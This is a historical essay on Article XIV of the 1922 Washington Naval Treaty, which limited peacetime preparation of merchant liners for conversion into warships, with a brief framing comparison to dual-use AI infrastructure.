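# Article XIV of the Washington Naval Treaty: the 1922 limit on preparing merchant ships for war, and what it implies for rules on AI infrastructure

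## What did Article XIV say, and what treaty was it part of?

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was an agreement among the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy to limit their navies, mainly their battleships and aircraft carriers. Article XIV, a single sentence, barred the five powers from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for later use as warships. The one exception allowed shipyards to strengthen a ship's decks and the structure underneath to bear guns of up to 6 inches in calibre (the inside diameter of the barrel).

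A fast passenger liner is a dual-use object, with both civilian and military uses. In peacetime it carries passengers and mail, but with guns on its decks and a naval crew aboard, it can stop and sink other ships. The negotiators of 1922 tried to limit its convertibility, or how quickly, cheaply and fully a civilian object can change over to military use. Anyone who wants rules on AI infrastructure (the specialised chips, data centres, networks and power supply behind AI models) faces a similar difficulty, because the same data centre can serve a hospital or an air force. Historians have written at length about the treaty's battleships but very little about Article XIV, so most of the evidence about the clause comes from treaty texts, conference records and histories of particular ships.

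Article XIV says that "No preparations shall be made in merchant ships in time of peace" for installing "warlike armaments" to convert the ships into "vessels of war" (warships). The exception is "the necessary stiffening of decks for the mounting of guns" no larger than 6 inches, or 152 millimetres. The State Department printed the English text in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922), its series of diplomatic papers. The official British print, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), has the same wording apart from a hyphen. The French text is equally authentic.

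Preparation here means peacetime work that shortens a later conversion. In the conversion itself, a navy takes over the ship, mounts the guns, puts its own officers in command and sends it to sea. Article XIV did not limit conversion once a war had begun. At most it could lengthen the conversion time, the time between the decision to convert a ship and its being ready to fight.

### The treaty around the clause

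The five delegations met in Washington from 12 November 1921 and signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Their governments wanted to avoid a new race to build warships so soon after the First World War. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history for the US Navy, put cost first among the reasons. The treaty's main measure was a cap on each power's total tonnage in the two most expensive kinds of ship.

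| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

"Capital ship" ordinarily meant a battleship or battlecruiser. The treaty defined it more broadly for future ships, as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre of more than 8 inches. The treaty measured tonnage as "standard displacement", the weight of a ship complete, crewed, armed and supplied for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The capital-ship figures governed replacement, and the fleets the powers kept at first differed from them. Britain, for instance, started with 580,450 tons and had to reduce that total.

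No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. Apart from a few listed exceptions, the powers could not lay down new capital ships for ten years from the opening day of the conference. Carriers were limited to 27,000 tons each, though each power was allowed two larger ones, and their guns could not exceed 8 inches.

The treaty limited the size of every other warship but not the number. Cruisers, the fast, medium-sized warships that scouted for the battle fleet and guarded or hunted merchant shipping, could not displace more than 10,000 tons, and those laid down after the treaty could not carry guns above 8 inches. Each power could build as many as it could pay for. The Americans had proposed to limit the number of cruisers too. According to a 1922 report to New Zealand's parliament, now at the National Library of New Zealand, the British had asked the conference to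 abolish the submarine. When that failed, they refused any limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and other craft that could hunt submarines. According to Somogyi and Blanton, a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to settle the matter, and cruisers had no ceilings until the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

Two other articles deal with ships that change their purpose. Article XIII prohibited the powers from converting ships marked for scrapping back into warships, complementing Article XIV's limit on preparing merchant ships for conversion. Article XI, which set the 10,000-ton limit, exempted vessels that a navy used as troop transports or in other supporting roles, such as a large liner carrying soldiers, provided they had not been built as fighting ships or taken under government control for fighting in peacetime.

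The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, when all five powers had deposited their ratifications in Washington. It was to run until 31 December 1936 and would have continued after that if no power had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the earliest possible date. Article XIV therefore bound the five powers for a little over thirteen years. A power at war could, after telling the others, suspend its obligations until the fighting stopped, including those under Article XIV. The only exceptions were Articles XIII and XVII (the latter on warships under construction for other countries).

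### Liners as cruisers

Merchant ships did not count toward any of these ceilings, whatever their size or speed. This mattered because the fastest of them could do some of a cruiser's work. They had the range to cross oceans, the speed to catch almost any cargo ship and enough deck space for a battery of medium guns. They had no armour and were enormous targets, so no admiral would have chosen to send one against a real cruiser, but they could patrol trade routes. The British called such a ship an armed merchant cruiser, meaning a civilian vessel, usually a fast liner, that was given guns and a naval crew and fought as a warship. This differs from defensive arming, in which a merchant ship goes on carrying cargo and uses a gun or two only to resist attack.

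Governments had been preparing liners for this role since at least the 1890s. Section 4 of the American ocean mail act of 1891, reproduced in a later Senate report, *Ocean mail service*, on EconBiz, required companies with mail contracts to build their new ships for "prompt and economical conversion into auxiliary naval cruisers", on plans agreed with the Secretary of the Navy. Each ship in the three faster classes had to be strong enough to carry and fire at least four guns of 6 inches or more. An existing ship could carry mail under the act only after a naval officer had inspected it and reported in writing, and the Secretary of the Navy had approved it. According to a copy of the act that New Zealand's parliament reprinted in 1901, also at the National Library of New Zealand, the government paid up to four dollars for every mile of the outward voyage for ships that could hold 20 knots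 at sea. The 1922 clause let shipyards stiffen decks for guns of up to 6 inches, the minimum size the 1891 act had required.

In Britain the Admiralty paid shipping lines directly. George Goschen, the minister in charge of the navy, described the arrangement to the House of Commons in April 1899 when asked about the subsidies for "merchant cruisers", according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. The additions to the ships' hulls included strengthening under the deck and a platform on the deck at each gun position. The guns and their mountings already existed and were "ready for issue to the ships". Goschen was also asked how many guns each ship would get, of what calibre, and where the navy stored them. He declined to answer, saying that publishing more was undesirable.

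The largest of these bargains was with Cunard. The Commons approved the agreement in August 1903, and Hansard (1908) shows that it was to run for twenty years. The government paid Cunard £150,000 a year. In return, a Treasury minister explained in Hansard (1913), it had the right to hire or buy two very fast liners, the *Lusitania* and the *Mauretania*, "as armed cruisers". Cunard also built the ships with a government loan, according to Steve Cobb in *Cunard caught in crossfire of WWI*. Cobb adds that under the earlier subsidies the companies had agreed construction details with the Admiralty, including provision for guns, protection for boilers and engines, and steering gear below the waterline. The builders' drawing in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Mauretania (1907)*, dated March 1908, was for the Admiralty, partly to show where the guns would go.

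When war came in August 1914, neither ship fought as a cruiser. Both had received subsidies for years, but they were too expensive to run on patrol. According to the University of Glasgow, the Admiralty gave up the idea of arming the *Lusitania* because of her size and fuel consumption, and she burned 900 to 1,000 tons of coal a day at full speed. The *Mauretania* became a troopship and then a hospital ship.

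Another Cunard liner, the *Carmania*, which the £150,000 did not cover, showed what such ships could do. The Admiralty hired her on 8 August 1914 and gave her eight 4.7-inch guns. She was 19,524 gross tons (a measure of enclosed volume, so not comparable with the treaty's tons). On 14 September, while searching for German raiders near the island of Trindade, some 740 miles east of Rio de Janeiro, she found the *Cap Trafalgar* taking on coal from two supply ships. The *Cap Trafalgar* was also a liner, new that March, and had become a German cruiser in the South Atlantic only two weeks before the fight, with two 4.1-inch guns from the gunboat *Eber* and six light quick-firing guns. Her crew had also taken down one of her three funnels and repainted the others so that she would pass for the *Carmania*, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *'Carmania' sinking the 'Cap Trafalgar' off Trinidade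 Island in the South Atlantic*.

Naval-History.Net's *Carmania v Cap Trafalgar Action* describes the fight. The *Carmania* fired a warning shot at 8,500 yards shortly after noon, and both ships opened rapid fire at 7,500 yards. They closed until the German light guns were in range, and the *Carmania*, her bridge burning, turned away in a full circle. The *Cap Trafalgar* then drew off and was out of range by half past one, but she was on fire and leaning further over. She capsized about 15 minutes later. The *Carmania* had taken 79 hits, with five holes at the waterline, and needed an escort to reach safety. Nine of her crew died within two days and a tenth died the following week.

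The action is evidence both for and against the usefulness of armed liners. Two civilian ships had become warships within weeks, one of them far from any dockyard, and each had enough gunpower to wreck the other. But the winner was out of action after a single fight with an opponent that had two medium guns, and an ordinary cruiser would have been a far more dangerous enemy.

### The Hague rules of 1907

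International law already addressed the conversion of merchant ships. In 1856 the European powers had abolished privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to attack enemy trade. In 1870, during the war with France, the King of Prussia invited German shipowners to lend their vessels to a volunteer navy. According to an introduction to the later convention, *Hague Convention (VII) on Conversion of Merchant Ships, 1907*, on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, this raised the question of whether such a fleet was privateering under another name. Governments needed a test to distinguish lawful converted warships from privateers.

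States agreed on rules for converting merchant ships into warships at The Hague on 18 October 1907. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's copy of *Hague Convention VII relating to the Conversion of Merchant Ships into War-Ships* has six substantive articles. A converted ship has the rights and duties of a warship only if it is under the direct authority and control of the state whose flag it flies. It must carry the outward marks of that state's warships. Its commander must hold a state commission and appear on the navy's list of officers, and its crew must be under military discipline. It must obey the laws of war, and the state must add the conversion to its list of warships as soon as possible. These rules applied only in wars where every belligerent was a party to the convention. Britain ratified it in 1909. The British print, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *International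 Convention Relative to the Conversion of Merchant-Ships into War-Ships* (1910), lists Britain, France, Italy and Japan among the participating powers, but not the United States.

The preamble leaves open whether a state may convert a ship on the high seas, because the delegates could not agree. In the Russo-Japanese war of 1904–05, Russian vessels had passed through the Dardanelles and the Suez Canal as merchant ships, then converted to cruisers and seized the steamer *Malacca*. In a 1912 speech, Elihu Root, an American statesman who later signed the Washington Treaty, recalled the anger this caused in England. The speech opens Scott's (1919) collection, *The Declaration of London, February 26, 1909*. A further conference in London in 1908–09 had conversion on its programme, but none of the nine chapters on the law of naval war in the resulting declaration covers it. The law was therefore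 still unsettled when the *Cap Trafalgar* was armed with guns from the *Eber* in 1914.

The Hague articles dealt with ships in wartime and contain nothing about gun platforms, stored guns or subsidy contracts before a war. Britain signed them in October 1907, and the Admiralty broke no rule when it received its drawing of the *Mauretania*'s gun positions the following March.

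## Why did the negotiators want a rule about merchant ships?

The Hague delegates had not addressed peacetime preparation, and the Americans raised the subject at Washington. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, presented a plan on the conference's opening day, 12 November 1921. It was mostly about scrapping battleships, but one sentence dealt with merchant fleets. Hughes reasoned that merchant ships matter more in war as navies shrink, so the powers would need rules on fitting them for conversion into warships. The plan did not propose a particular rule. The subject came up again at the end of December in separate arguments over cruisers and submarines.

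Much of the evidence for those weeks comes from press cables to New Zealand newspapers, which mix official summaries of the meetings with talk picked up from the delegations. The summaries are more reliable, though they paraphrase the speakers.

### Japan and the cruiser limit

On Friday 30 December the five-power naval committee discussed limiting cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, Japan's navy minister, accepted the proposal and said that the committee should also consider large, fast merchant ships if the limit was to be effective, according to the official summary in the New Zealand Herald's *Arms of France* (1922). The Australian Press Association's *Washington Conference* (1922) refers instead to merchant ships "of big tonnage" and doesn't mention speed. Hughes, the chairman, called the matter very important and postponed it. Italy also accepted the cruiser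 limit, while the French waited for instructions from Paris.

Neither version gives Kato's reasons, so this explanation is inferred from his remark. Since the proposed limit did not cover merchant ships, a shipyard could build a liner strong enough for 8-inch guns, or heavier ones, without breaking the limit. The reasoning in Hughes's plan, that tighter limits on warships made uncounted ships more valuable, also applied to cruisers.

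The negotiators should have been a little less worried about this, since the *Lusitania* and the *Mauretania* had proved too expensive to run as cruisers in 1914.

### Submarines and the word "merchant ship"

The British came to Washington hoping to abolish the submarine. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, the report of New Zealand's delegate (Salmond, 1922), gives part of their case. On average, only nine or ten German submarines had operated near Britain at any one time during the war, yet the British had needed at least 3,000 craft to counter them. According to a December 1921 cable from the Australian Press Association, the British also planned to argue that once warships had learned to beat the submarine, the Germans turned it on defenceless merchant ships. France, Italy and Japan opposed abolition when the committee debated it on 22 December. The Italians replied that surface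 ships could be just as brutal, and that everything depended on the captain and his orders.

The American delegate Elihu Root then proposed to restrict submarines. According to The Spectator (1922), he admitted that he wanted to stop navies from using them against trade. Under his resolutions, a warship had to order a merchant ship to stop for a search before seizing it. It could attack only if the ship refused, and could sink it only after moving the crew and passengers to safety. A submarine that could not follow these rules had to let the ship go. Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, suggested that the five powers go further and immediately give up submarine attacks on one another's trade. The final text also allowed any power to try an officer who broke the rules as if for piracy, even if he had acted under orders.

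These rules depended on what counted as a merchant ship. A submarine that surfaced to stop a liner was easy to damage and within range of any gun on the liner's deck. A liner that a government had converted under the Hague rules was a warship, and the resolutions did not protect it. But the British meant to go on arming merchant ships in wartime and to claim protection for them. A liner with strengthened decks was also a merchant ship on any reading while its guns were still in a naval store. A submarine captain might therefore have to spare a ship that would be hunting him a few weeks later, and he risked trial as a pirate if he judged wrongly.

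The French delegation probably wanted a definition because merchant ships that an enemy could convert into cruisers would otherwise be safe from French submarines until they were armed. The Taranaki Daily News's *The Submarine* (1921) reported that by 29 December the French were asking for a strict interpretation of "merchantmen", agreed by every nation, before they would commit themselves. A few days later, the correspondent quoted in *Arms of France* expected them to ask the conference for a definition that would "prevent large and swift vessels being converted into cruisers". Kato had raised the same ships as a gap in the cruiser limit.

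British distrust of France made agreement harder. At the meeting where Kato spoke, Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the British navy, read aloud from articles in the French naval staff's *Revue maritime* that defended the way the Germans had used submarines and looked forward to the overthrow of British sea power. Admiral de Bon, for France, called the articles a monstrosity and said their author did not speak for the navy. On the same day, Admiral G. A. Ballard, a former director of British naval operations, warned in a London newspaper that 90,000 tons of French submarines could make the Channel more dangerous to British battleships than the Germans had made the North Sea. The British had no reason to accept a definition that exposed more of their ships to those submarines.

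Root also did not want to hand the text to lawyers. Delegates from Britain, France, Italy and Japan supported his restatement of the existing law but wanted a legal committee to draft it. Sir John Salmond, a judge, thought a committee of jurists was unnecessary but said the conference should have a chance to fix the text's ambiguities and formal defects. Root asked whether any delegation could go home and report only that it had referred the matter to jurists. His resolutions passed without a definition of "merchant vessel".

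The committee adopted the resolutions on 5 January, according to The Spectator. The French had received new instructions from Paris and no longer pressed for a definition, but the Italians continued to. The British insisted that they would arm merchant ships in wartime regardless of the new submarine rules, and the committee left each nation to settle the question when war came, according to the Auckland Star's *Submarine Limits* (1922). The resolutions went into a separate treaty, which the five powers signed on the same day as the naval one. France never ratified it, so it never took effect.

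### From the question to the clause

The problem of conversion went to the naval experts. According to *Arms of France*, a subcommittee was already drawing up recommendations on "what are merchant vessels" and on building warships. The Otago Daily Times' *World's Peace* (1922) reported that on 4 January the British did not expect the French to press their views on arming merchant ships, but still thought some rules would follow.

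The rule appears in a cable of 9 January, ten days after Kato spoke and four weeks before the signing, which the Taranaki Daily News printed as *Naval Holiday* (1922). Its correspondent described a draft treaty under which shipyards could not strengthen merchant ships to carry guns of more than 6 inches. He also reported a stronger idea, to forbid governments to subsidise companies that built ships capable of carrying heavy guns, but did not report who suggested it. That idea is not in the treaty. Leaving it out suited Britain, whose twenty-year agreement with Cunard had not run out, and the United States, whose mail act of 1891 had tied payments to a ship's fitness for war.

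The same committee failed to find a workable rule for aircraft. The same cable reports its resolution, which called it impracticable for the present to limit the number or characteristics of aircraft, "either commercial or military". For ships, the experts had settled on a rule about one visible kind of preparation. They did not try to limit the size, speed or number of liners, although Kato and the French had complained about size and speed.

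None of these accounts identifies who wrote the clause, who asked for the exception for deck stiffening or why the limit was 6 inches. Salmond explained that the treaty restricted the rebuilding of old battleships to prevent evasion, but he listed the clause on merchant ships among several "supplementary restrictions" without giving a reason for it. An answer is most likely to be in one of two printed records. The U.S. Naval War College (1921) reprinted the minutes of the committee's 21 meetings together with the American plan. The records of the subcommittees fill a separate 747-page volume, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), published in Washington.

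The powers' interests suggest some explanations, but these are inferences. The exception for strengthened decks suited Britain well. Britain had just insisted on its right to arm merchant ships in wartime, and the Admiralty had paid for strengthened decks long before the war of 1914. Under a complete ban, British shipyards would have had to do all the strengthening after war broke out, when they would be busiest. The Americans had a motive too, because their own law required the faster mail ships to be able to carry guns of at least 6 inches, and a lower limit on gun size would have conflicted with it.

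The 6-inch limit was one step below the 8 inches that the treaty allowed on cruisers. A liner with 6-inch guns could sink cargo ships and fight other liners, but the largest new cruisers would outgun it. The correspondent of 9 January adds, in a confusingly worded sentence, that the draft did not limit guns of 6 inches or less, apparently on auxiliary craft (the smaller warships). If so, the drafters may already have considered guns of that size not worth limiting.

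### What each power stood to gain or lose

Britain had the most to lose from a strict ban, because it needed ships to protect its trade and had the most fast liners, including the *Mauretania*, which still held the Atlantic speed record. But the clause as signed restricted it little. Existing liners could keep their fittings, since the clause covered only new preparations, and new liners could have decks strong enough for the guns that the Admiralty had usually wanted. The British also held that war would free them from every restriction on building warships, a view that the Japanese shared, according to the Taranaki Daily News's *Submarine War* (1922). At worst, Britain would lose some time at the start of a war.

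The United States had a large navy but few fast passenger ships. Its one giant liner, the *Leviathan*, was a German ship the government had seized in 1917, and it lay idle during the conference. A rule against conversion therefore restricted Britain more than the United States. The exception removed much of that American advantage. In 1927, when liners became the subject of an open quarrel, *Time* reported that American navy officials had long worried about British liners that needed only guns to become warships.

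Kato had a stronger interest than anyone in closing the gap he pointed out, because Japan would have started behind in any contest to arm merchant ships and had less money to catch up. Japan had accepted three-fifths of the American and British capital-ship tonnage. The Australian Press Association reported American calculations that Japan had about 190,000 tons of smaller surface warships, built and building, against about 575,000 for the United States. Japan also had few liners, and none came near the *Mauretania* in size or speed. An American naval writer, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), estimated that Japan had been spending nearly half of its national revenue on the navy, while the American navy took less than a tenth of federal revenue.

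France was weak at sea because the war on land had taken its money and materials. White (1969), in *The French Navy and the Washington Conference*, describes obsolete ships, low morale and an underfunded ministry. Submarines were a cheap way for such a navy to threaten a stronger one, but the Root resolutions took away their most useful target, merchant ships. A narrow definition of "merchant ship" would have made some of those ships targets again. A ban on preparing liners for war was worth less to the French, although it did mean fewer enemy cruisers in the opening weeks of a war. France planned to bring soldiers from Africa across the Mediterranean in wartime, and White gives this as the purpose of its naval policy there.

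Italy wanted to equal France, and it had secured the same tonnage in battleships and carriers. Its delegates were willing to accept a small submarine fleet if France's was no bigger, and to use submarines only for defence. It is therefore odd that Italy kept arguing for a definition after France had stopped. The most likely reason is that even a submarine commander on defence had to know which ships he could attack, but the cables do not record Italy's arguments.

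## What did the clause forbid, and what did it allow?

The signed text of Article XIV banned every preparation inside a merchant ship for arming it as a warship, except stiffening the decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. A common summary is that it banned fitting merchant ships for guns larger than 6 inches, and the press cable of 9 January 1922 described the draft in much the same way. That rule would have let a shipyard give a liner 6-inch gun mountings and a magazine (a protected store for shells and powder) while she was still carrying passengers, which the signed text forbade.

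John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, interpreted the clause strictly. He reported to his government that the powers would not make "any preparations" for war in merchant ships in peacetime, apart from the necessary stiffening of decks for 6-inch guns.

### The wording

The treaty defines capital ships, aircraft carriers and standard displacement, but not "preparations", "merchant ships" or "vessels of war", so anyone applying Article XIV has to rely on the ordinary meaning of those words and on how the treaty uses them elsewhere. The treaty created no court or commission to settle disagreements. A government that objected to another power's liners could complain through its diplomats. It could also ask for a conference if it thought a change of circumstances had affected its own naval security.

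"Preparations" is a broad word, and the drafters did not narrow it. They were more precise in the treaty's rules for scrapping battleships, which list eight groups of equipment that a navy had to remove to end a ship's "warlike service", from guns and range-finders to wireless sets and landing platforms (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). Article XIV has no such list and sets no minimum size for a preparation to count.

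Article XIV also doesn't specify who must refrain. Article V, on the size of battleships, covers ships "constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" the five powers, which clearly includes private shipyards working for foreign customers. Article XIV has no such phrase. In Salmond's paraphrase, the contracting powers "will not make" preparations. On that reading, a shipping line could have strengthened its decks for 8-inch guns without breaking the treaty, as long as no government was involved. A wider reading that also covers private companies is probably better, because they built and owned most liners, and a rule that bound only governments would have been easy to get around.

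In July 1922, a minister introducing a bill to carry out the treaty told the Commons that the government had no power to stop a private firm from building ships of any size or character (Hansard, 1922). The bill therefore required an Admiralty licence to build a ship of war, and offenders risked up to two years in prison and the loss of the ship. The minister went through the treaty's articles on battleships, aircraft carriers and cruisers, but did not mention Article XIV.

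The ban was also limited to preparations "in merchant ships". This covered work on the hull, decks and fittings, and probably work on a liner still under construction, since a yard would do most of the work then. It did not cover anything a government did ashore. The clause applied to cargo ships and tankers as well as liners, and set no minimum size or speed.

The clause banned work on a merchant ship only if the work was for installing "warlike armaments" and the purpose of installing them was to convert the ship into a vessel of war. More powerful engines do not meet the first condition, because they do not help anyone install a gun. A gun for self-defence does not meet the second, because the ship carrying it remains a merchant ship. Both conditions depend on purpose, and a builder could often give a peaceful reason for adding steel to a ship.

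The clause's one exception allowed "the necessary stiffening of decks for the mounting of guns" of up to 6-inch calibre. The word "necessary" implies that a yard could not make a deck much stronger than a 6-inch gun required. The exception did not cover the gun mountings themselves, but it set no limit on the number of gun positions, so a company could lawfully have stiffened a liner's decks for twenty guns.

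A British minister's answer in 1938 suggests that governments took a relaxed view of the exception. The Washington Treaty had ended by then, but the London Naval Treaty of 1936 had a similar clause with a limit of 6.1 inches. The MP Emanuel Shinwell asked about an Italian announcement that 44 planned merchant ships would have "facilities for the mounting of 6.1-inch guns". Geoffrey Shakespeare replied for the Admiralty that the treaty permitted stiffening decks for such guns, and that there was "nothing unusual" about it in modern merchant ships of all nations (Hansard, 1938). "Facilities" could have meant more than stiffened decks, but his answer treated the two as the same.

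### Why 6 inches?

The effect of a gun on a ship's deck suggests why a line near 6 inches was practical. When a gun fires, the shell leaves with a momentum p, its mass times its speed. The barrel moves backward with the same momentum. If the barrel has a mass M, its speed is p/M and its kinetic energy is p²/(2M). A braking system in the mounting then stops it over a recoil distance d. The average braking force F, multiplied by that distance, must equal the energy absorbed, so:

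F = p²/(2Md)

The mounting passes this force to the deck.

The naval reference site NavWeaps has figures for the British 8-inch Mark VIII, designed in 1923 for cruisers built under the treaty. The 6-inch Mark XII is a good smaller gun for comparison. According to NavWeaps, it entered service in 1914, and the Royal Navy later used it on armed merchant cruisers. The site gives no recoil distance for the 6-inch gun, so the calculation assumes the same distance as for the 8-inch gun.

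| | 6-inch Mark XII | 8-inch Mark VIII |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of shell | 45.4 kg | 116.1 kg |
| Speed of shell | 853 m/s | 855 m/s |
| Momentum, p | 38,700 kg m/s | 99,300 kg m/s |
| Mass of gun, M | 6,998 kg | 17,476 kg |
| Recoil speed, p/M | 5.5 m/s | 5.7 m/s |
| Recoil energy, p²/(2M) | 107,000 J | 282,000 J |
| Recoil distance, d | 0.61 m (assumed) | 0.61 m |
| Average force, F | 175,000 N | 462,000 N |

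The 6-inch gun pushes on its mounting with an average force equal to the weight of about 18 tonnes, and the 8-inch gun with about 47 tonnes, 2.6 times as much. The two shells leave at almost the same speed, so the difference comes mostly from the shell's weight.

The force depends on the assumed recoil distance, because a gun that stops sooner pushes harder. If the 6-inch gun recoiled only 16 inches (0.41 m), its average force would be about 263,000 newtons, and the 8-inch gun's would still be nearly 1.8 times as great. The forces would be equal only if the 6-inch gun stopped within 23 centimetres. Peak forces were higher than these averages, and the formula also ignores the momentum of the powder gases, which increased the force of both guns. Including the gases would barely change the ratio, because each gun's powder charge weighed about a quarter as much as its shell.

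The weight of the mounting mattered more than recoil. A single mounting for the 6-inch gun weighed about 14 tons, and its crew turned and elevated it by hand. A single mounting for a British 7.5-inch gun weighed about 46 tons, according to NavWeaps, and had an electric motor and a hydraulic pump to help move it. The 8-inch guns on the new cruisers went into twin turrets. The first type weighed 205 tons, 50 more than its designers expected. Hoists carried shells and powder up to the guns from rooms deep in the ship.

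A shipyard could put a 14-ton gun on a liner by adding beams and pillars under the deck. A turret like those on the cruisers would have needed an opening through several decks, with the ship designed around it. An 8-inch gun could be mounted without a turret, as the British did with six single coastal guns near Dover in the Second World War. But each shell weighed 256 pounds, against 100 pounds for the 6-inch, so a crew could hardly have kept one firing for long without machinery to lift them.

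A limit of 6 inches therefore let the powers prepare liners for about the largest gun that a stiffened deck could support and a crew could work by hand. A 6-inch Mark XII could reach about 13,500 yards at an elevation of 15 degrees, the original maximum for the mountings that most armed merchant cruisers used in the Second World War. The new cruisers' 8-inch guns could reach more than 30,000 yards. Naval gunners rarely hit anything at the limit of their range, but a cruiser could still fire from beyond the reach of the liner's guns.

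### Hard cases

The clause gives a fairly clear answer for most of the things a government might have done to get a liner ready.

| Peacetime preparation | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building a magazine for 6-inch shells | No | The exception covers only the stiffening of decks |
| Fixing gun mountings to the deck for use after conversion | No | The exception covers the deck under the mounting, not the mounting |
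| Storing the guns ashore | Yes | The work is not "in" the ship |
| Keeping conversion plans in an office | Yes | The work is not "in" the ship |
| Building the ship for high speed | Yes | Speed does not help anyone install armaments |
| Adding watertight compartments | Almost certainly | They limit flooding and do not help anyone install armaments |

The magazine is the best test of the common summary. The clause allowed only the stiffening of decks to mount guns of up to 6 inches, so it did not allow a storeroom for their shells, though someone might argue that permission to prepare for the guns implies it. A disguised magazine would have been harder to judge. A company could build a hold with insulated walls and pipes for flooding it, and say that it was for inflammable cargo. The hold would have been lawful if that was true, but unlawful if the Admiralty had asked for it as a magazine.

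The permitted items in the table were valuable. Before 1914 the Admiralty had kept guns and mountings "ready for issue" to subsidised liners, and it held a drawing of the *Mauretania*'s gun positions. Article XIV would have allowed both. In July 1937, after the treaty had expired, the minister in charge of the navy confirmed that it was building up a reserve of guns for arming merchant ships (Hansard, 1937), which Article XIV would also have allowed. Nor did the article limit high speed, the feature that one account of Kato's complaint mentions, even if a government paid for it with war in mind.

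Some other cases are open to argument.

The Admiralty's pre-war strengthening under the deck would clearly fall within the exception for "stiffening of decks". The platform on top might too, if it only spread the gun's weight over more of the deck. A steel ring with bolt holes cut to fit a particular mounting looks more like the first part of the mounting. A government that wanted to fit one could cite the words "for the mounting of guns", while a government that objected could cite "stiffening of decks".

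Liners such as the *Mauretania* could keep their existing fittings, but it is unclear whether their owners could replace an old gun platform that had rusted. Article XIX, which froze the fortification of certain Pacific islands, expressly allowed the normal repair and replacement of worn-out equipment, but Article XIV has no such sentence. A strict reader would conclude that the owners could not replace the platform unless it counted as deck stiffening, while a more lenient reader would answer that a replacement left the ship no readier for war than before.

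**Flight decks.** Navies converted merchant ships into aircraft carriers in the Second World War, and a liner or tanker with a long, clear upper deck and large lifts would be much easier to convert. Whether such fittings were preparations for "warlike armaments" depends on what "armaments" includes. The treaty's articles on aircraft carriers use "armament" for guns but not for aircraft, and its scrapping rules list landing platforms separately from guns and torpedoes. This suggests that Article XIV did not cover flight-deck fittings at all. The opposing argument is that "warlike armaments" is a wider phrase than "armament", and that aircraft are a carrier's main weapons. If so, the fittings were completely forbidden, because the exception covers only guns of up to 6 inches.

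In 1913 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, told the Commons that the Admiralty would arm some merchant steamers in peacetime "for the purposes of defence only", with their owners' agreement (Hansard 1913). The Spectator explained that some great powers had reserved the right to convert their merchant ships into cruisers, so the Admiralty arranged for several liners to carry their own equipment and paid for everything except the structural alterations.

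Read literally, Article XIV would have allowed this programme of arming merchant ships for defence. It banned only preparations for converting them into warships, and a ship that goes on trading under a civilian master is not a warship by the Hague tests of 1907. The 6-inch limit doesn't apply to defensive guns either, because it is part of an exception to that ban. Oddly, this means a government could mount a gun on a liner for defence but could not build an empty magazine for a later conversion.

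Other governments would have had good reason to object, because a liner with guns on board was closer to being a cruiser than a liner with only stiffened decks was. They would have had to judge the guns' purpose from their arrangement. One gun at the stern, pointing at a pursuer, is easy to explain as defence, but the eight guns the *Carmania* carried in 1914 are not. The British had a cheaper option that raised fewer problems. In 1919 the Cabinet approved a policy of strengthening merchant ships during construction so that guns could be fitted quickly, according to Maritime Archives' *Defensively Armed Merchant Ships*. It dropped the obligation later that year, after shipowners objected to the cost. If the policy had lasted, it would have been lawful as a defensive measure and, for guns of up to 6 inches, also under the exception.

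### What changed when war began

Article XIV applied only "in time of peace". Once a power was at war, its shipyards could fit its liners with the magazines and mountings that the clause had forbidden. A neutral power was still bound, even if it expected to join the war within weeks. On a literal reading, a colonial campaign would have ended the "time of peace" for the country fighting it, but it is hard to believe the other four powers would have let Britain or France use that excuse to prepare liners for conversion.

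Article XI was a separate obstacle to arming large liners. Its 10,000-ton limit covered warships that a power acquired as well as those it built, and its text did not restrict it to peacetime. A liner the size of the *Carmania* displaced far more than 10,000 tons. The exemption for troop transports and other supporting ships did not cover armed merchant cruisers, because they were meant to fight.

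A 20,000-ton liner built after the treaty, then taken over by the navy and armed with 6-inch guns, would have met the treaty's broad definition of a capital ship. Article III barred the powers from acquiring new capital ships except as replacements for old ones. The Admiralty might have argued that it had only hired the ship, as it hired the *Carmania*, and had not "acquired" her. The drafters can hardly have meant to put armed liners in the same class as battleships.

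Article XXII allowed a power at war to suspend all but two of the treaty's articles, after giving notice, if it judged that the war affected its naval security. Articles III and XI then no longer prevented it from using a large armed liner. The two articles it could not suspend banned the use of scrapped battleships and foreign customers' warships. These exceptions show that the negotiators had thought about where a navy might find extra ships in wartime, and they left merchant ships available.

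The remaining powers had to consult about changes to the treaty. If they could not agree, any of them could also suspend its own treaty obligations by giving notice. A neutral power could therefore stop being bound by Article XIV before entering a war, but only after another power had suspended the treaty and the consultations had failed.

Salmond thought that, apart from minor details, the treaty would stop operating once war broke out. He wrote that it put no limit on the weapons with which states could fight and "merely limits the weapons which they may prepare for that purpose" in peacetime. This is slightly too simple, because Article XI stayed in force until a power gave notice, under a procedure Salmond himself had described. But his remark fits Article XIV exactly, since that article applied only in peacetime. Once war broke out, a government could lawfully arm a liner and send it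 to sea as soon as its shipyards finished the work. The clause restrained a government most in the last months of peace, when it could see a war coming but still could not begin building magazines in its merchant ships.

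## How could one country tell whether another was complying?

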